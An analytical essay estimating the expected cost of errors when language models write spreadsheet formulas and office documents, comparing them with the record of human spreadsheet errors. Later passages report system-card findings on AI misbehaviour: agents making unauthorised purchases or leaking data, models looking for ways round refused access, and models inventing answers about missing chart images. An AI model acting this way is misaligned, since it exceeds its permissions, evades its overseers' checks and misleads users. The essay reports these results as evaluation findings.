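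The low value for the share missed comes from Beck and colleagues' experiment, in which people missed 18% of figures with wrong digits. The high value assumes that nobody checks anything, which is too pessimistic for most offices. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans, and many said that they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. But the survey doesn't show how many errors they catch, and comparing output with online sources wouldn't catch an error in the charity's repair costs, because no website lists them.

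*To Err Is Human* supplies the high value for the share of errors that matter. Human reviewers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes (33%) substantive. The AI checker judged 76 substantive, and the two agreed on only 62. Whether an error matters is therefore partly opinion, even when the error is known.

The losses used in this estimate are guesses. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures and concludes that the harm depends on what an organisation uses the spreadsheet for, not on the type of error. A £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already fragile. A similar error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

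Rare, large losses also strongly affect the average. If one error in 10,000 costs £1 million and the rest cost nothing, the average loss is £100, the middle value in the table. Someone who followed up a few hundred ordinary errors would probably find no loss.

### Which factor changes the answer most

The high total is 165,000 times the low one, but it is unlikely that every factor is at the same extreme. It is more useful to start from the middle total of £640 and change one factor at a time:

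| Factor changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from each | £64 | £6,400 |
| Errors per output | £64 | £3,200 |
| Share that matters | £200 | £1,320 |
| Share missed | £320 | £1,600 |

The total varies most with the loss from each error, but only because that factor has the widest range. Halving any factor would halve the total. The table is therefore a better guide to what researchers should measure than to what offices should fix. An office might find it easier to halve the share of errors it misses than the loss from each one.

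The number of outputs matters as much as the error rate. If a model makes half as many errors per output but produces twice as many outputs, the total stays at £640.

Something similar happened within single answers. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But its answers were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake, because they contained more claims, according to the newsletter writer karozieminski.

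The £640 is also only an average, based on 6.4 errors a month that matter and that people miss. If errors are independent, the range within one standard deviation of the average is about £390 to £890. If the correlation between any two outputs' errors is 0.007, as in the invented example of a thousand offices, the range is about £50 to £1,230.

Multiplying these figures by the number of Copilot users wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the harm to a whole country, because nobody seems to have measured how many outputs those users use, and the loss from each error is a guess.

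### What people would have done without the model

The £640 figure leaves out the errors that people would have made themselves. If they had written the same 10,000 formulas by hand, with the 3.9% error rate from laboratory experiments, and missed 40% of their errors, 156 errors would have remained, compared with 40 in the model's middle case. Unchecked, the model would leave fewer errors than people only if its error rate were below about 1.6%. At a 5% error rate, it would leave 500.

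People may also use the model for work they would otherwise have skipped. If half of the 10,000 outputs were extra work, people working by hand would have left only 78 errors, and an unchecked model would need an error rate below about 0.8% to leave fewer. The extra work may still be worth having, even with a few more mistakes.

A model's 62% failure rate on GDP.xlsx can't fairly be compared with people's 3.9%, because the benchmark's tasks were chosen from those on which models had failed. People also do badly on tasks chosen to cause trouble. Coblenz and colleagues tested five known risks in Google Sheets, such as formulas going wrong when rows move. For four of them, between 30% and 83% of participants made the error in question, and for the fifth, nobody did.

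The same experiment suggests that the alternative to a language model could be a better spreadsheet than today's. Kale, the researchers' redesigned spreadsheet, eliminated errors in four of seven cases where more than half of the Google Sheets users had made them. However, its way of sorting caused new errors for two participants.

The calculation should also include the tool's benefits. Average users of ChatGPT's business version report saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). OpenAI also tested GPT‑5.2 on GDPval, a set of well-specified work tasks from 44 occupations. Expert judges rated its work as good as a professional's or better in 71% of comparisons. But an expert can prefer a workbook without noticing an error in it, so these ratings don't measure accuracy.

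In the middle case the expected loss is 6.4p per output. If an hour of someone's time is worth £20, the tool breaks even when it saves about 12 seconds per output, after subtracting checking time. In the high case the loss is £16.50 per output, and it would have to save about 50 minutes. Most plausible combinations probably favour using the tool.

But a tool that is worth using overall can still do diffuse harm to people who never chose it, because the losses may not fall on those who save the time. The charity's manager would have saved a few minutes, and the tenants would have had the leak. In Gallatin County, one of Thorne and Collins's cases, a spreadsheet error made taxpayers overpay by a total of $8.5 million.

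### How language models differ from formulas

When Copilot writes =SUM(B2:B13) into a cell, it produces an ordinary formula that anyone can inspect and that gives repeatable results. Software can also examine the formula's structure without a language model, which is called static analysis. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends combining static analysis with language models, because static analysis can give firmer guarantees for the parts it covers. For formulas like this, the spreadsheet record should be a fairly good guide.

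The comparison with spreadsheets is a worse guide if the model types a figure such as £233,000 into a cell or writes a paragraph about a repair budget. A wrong sentence has no cell references to follow, so a checker has to go back to the evidence. This probably raises the share of errors that people miss.

Models also seem to handle strictly structured files better than prose. Laban and colleagues had models edit a file and then undo the edit, and compared the result with the original. After 20 such steps, 17 of the 19 models had kept Python files essentially intact. The best model kept files essentially intact in only 11 of the 52 fields, and models generally did worse on ordinary language and on specialised documents such as earnings statements.

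Requests to a model have an advantage over formulas because they describe the intended calculation. According to *Correctness is not enough*, few spreadsheets, if any, come with an adequate description of what they are meant to do. If the manager's software keeps her request, "add up the repair costs for all twelve buildings", a checker can compare it with the formula. This would lower the share of errors missed, but only if somebody reads both.

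**Changes by the vendor.** A software company can replace a model for millions of people in a day, whereas each person who misunderstands a formula has to learn about the mistake. OpenAI changed the default models in ChatGPT in August 2026, and according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the new main model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the old default on three sets of hard prompts. By contrast, Microsoft took 19 years to give users a good way to stop Excel from converting gene names.

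The same power can also spread a fault. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the share of real answers that misrepresented what the model had done fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. But OpenAI also tested both models with questions about charts whose images it had removed. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.1 answered anyway 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 89%. A spreadsheet cell often has to hold a single number too, so a fault like this could fill a column with invented figures.

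Central changes could therefore raise or lower the average error rate. They also make errors more correlated, except where customers stay on different versions. For example, after the August update, people using OpenAI's coding tool still had the July models.

**Fluent output.** A model's answer usually looks finished, which may make people less suspicious of it. They may instead be more suspicious, because Kelley and colleagues found that most people know AI makes mistakes, whereas spreadsheet authors tend to trust their own work. Fluent output probably raises the share of errors people miss, because someone who didn't write a formula also knows less about it.

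Thorne and Collins describe an Australian racecourse where experienced staff knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction. After those staff left, the organisers ran the 2026 Hobart Cup about 37 metres short. If a model wrote the spreadsheet, there may never have been anyone who knew how it worked.

People's error rates have stayed in about the same range for decades, while models' error rates have fallen quickly. In the ChatGPT conversations OpenAI measured, 20.6% of answers from the older GPT-4o had a major error, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5's reasoning version. Any fixed estimate of errors per output will soon be too high for the same tasks, though people may give better models harder tasks.

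Models can also check work, which reduces the share of errors missed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93, so their misses overlapped only partly. The seven errors that all the systems missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't count false alarms, which would determine whether an office could practically use all the systems at once.

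A spreadsheet only recalculates, but newer tools can rearrange a workbook, send messages and make purchases without step-by-step instructions. Chi and colleagues warn of unintended changes to a file's structure and recommend human review and clear logs of edits. The calculation above doesn't cover all the harm such tools could do, because they can delete a file or pay the wrong supplier without producing an output for anyone to check.

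OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions designed to cause trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. When the models were given the usual instructions about when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%.

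In another test, the model met a barrier such as a refusal of access. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way round it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. The situations were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Spreadsheet formulas have no equivalent behaviour, so we can't use the record of spreadsheet errors to estimate how often a model will do this.

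### Are spreadsheets the right comparison?

The best reason to use spreadsheets as a comparison is that much of the harm depends on how the office works. The charity's board would approve a plausible total whether a person or a model wrote the formula, and its tenants would suffer the same leak. Thorne and Collins expect AI-assisted spreadsheets to inherit wrong formulas, hidden data and badly controlled files. The record is also long enough to show that organisations can make a common kind of error for decades without finding out how much harm it does them. Few other technologies offer as much evidence about small mistakes in ordinary work.

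The most serious objection is that the numbers taken from spreadsheets depend on who built the spreadsheets. The people who built the ones Powell and colleagues audited may already have caught the most important errors as they worked. If a model builds the workbook and the manager reads only the total, nobody may catch those errors. More of the remaining errors could then be in figures that matter, and the 16% would be too low. A model's errors might instead occur where they do less harm than people's errors do, but no study has compared the two.

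This objection applies more to the values in the calculation than to its structure. An error still has to go unnoticed and affect a decision before it does harm, whether a person or a model made it. The borrowed values are most reasonable when a model writes a few formulas and someone who knows the work reads them, and least reasonable when an agent builds the whole file and passes it on.
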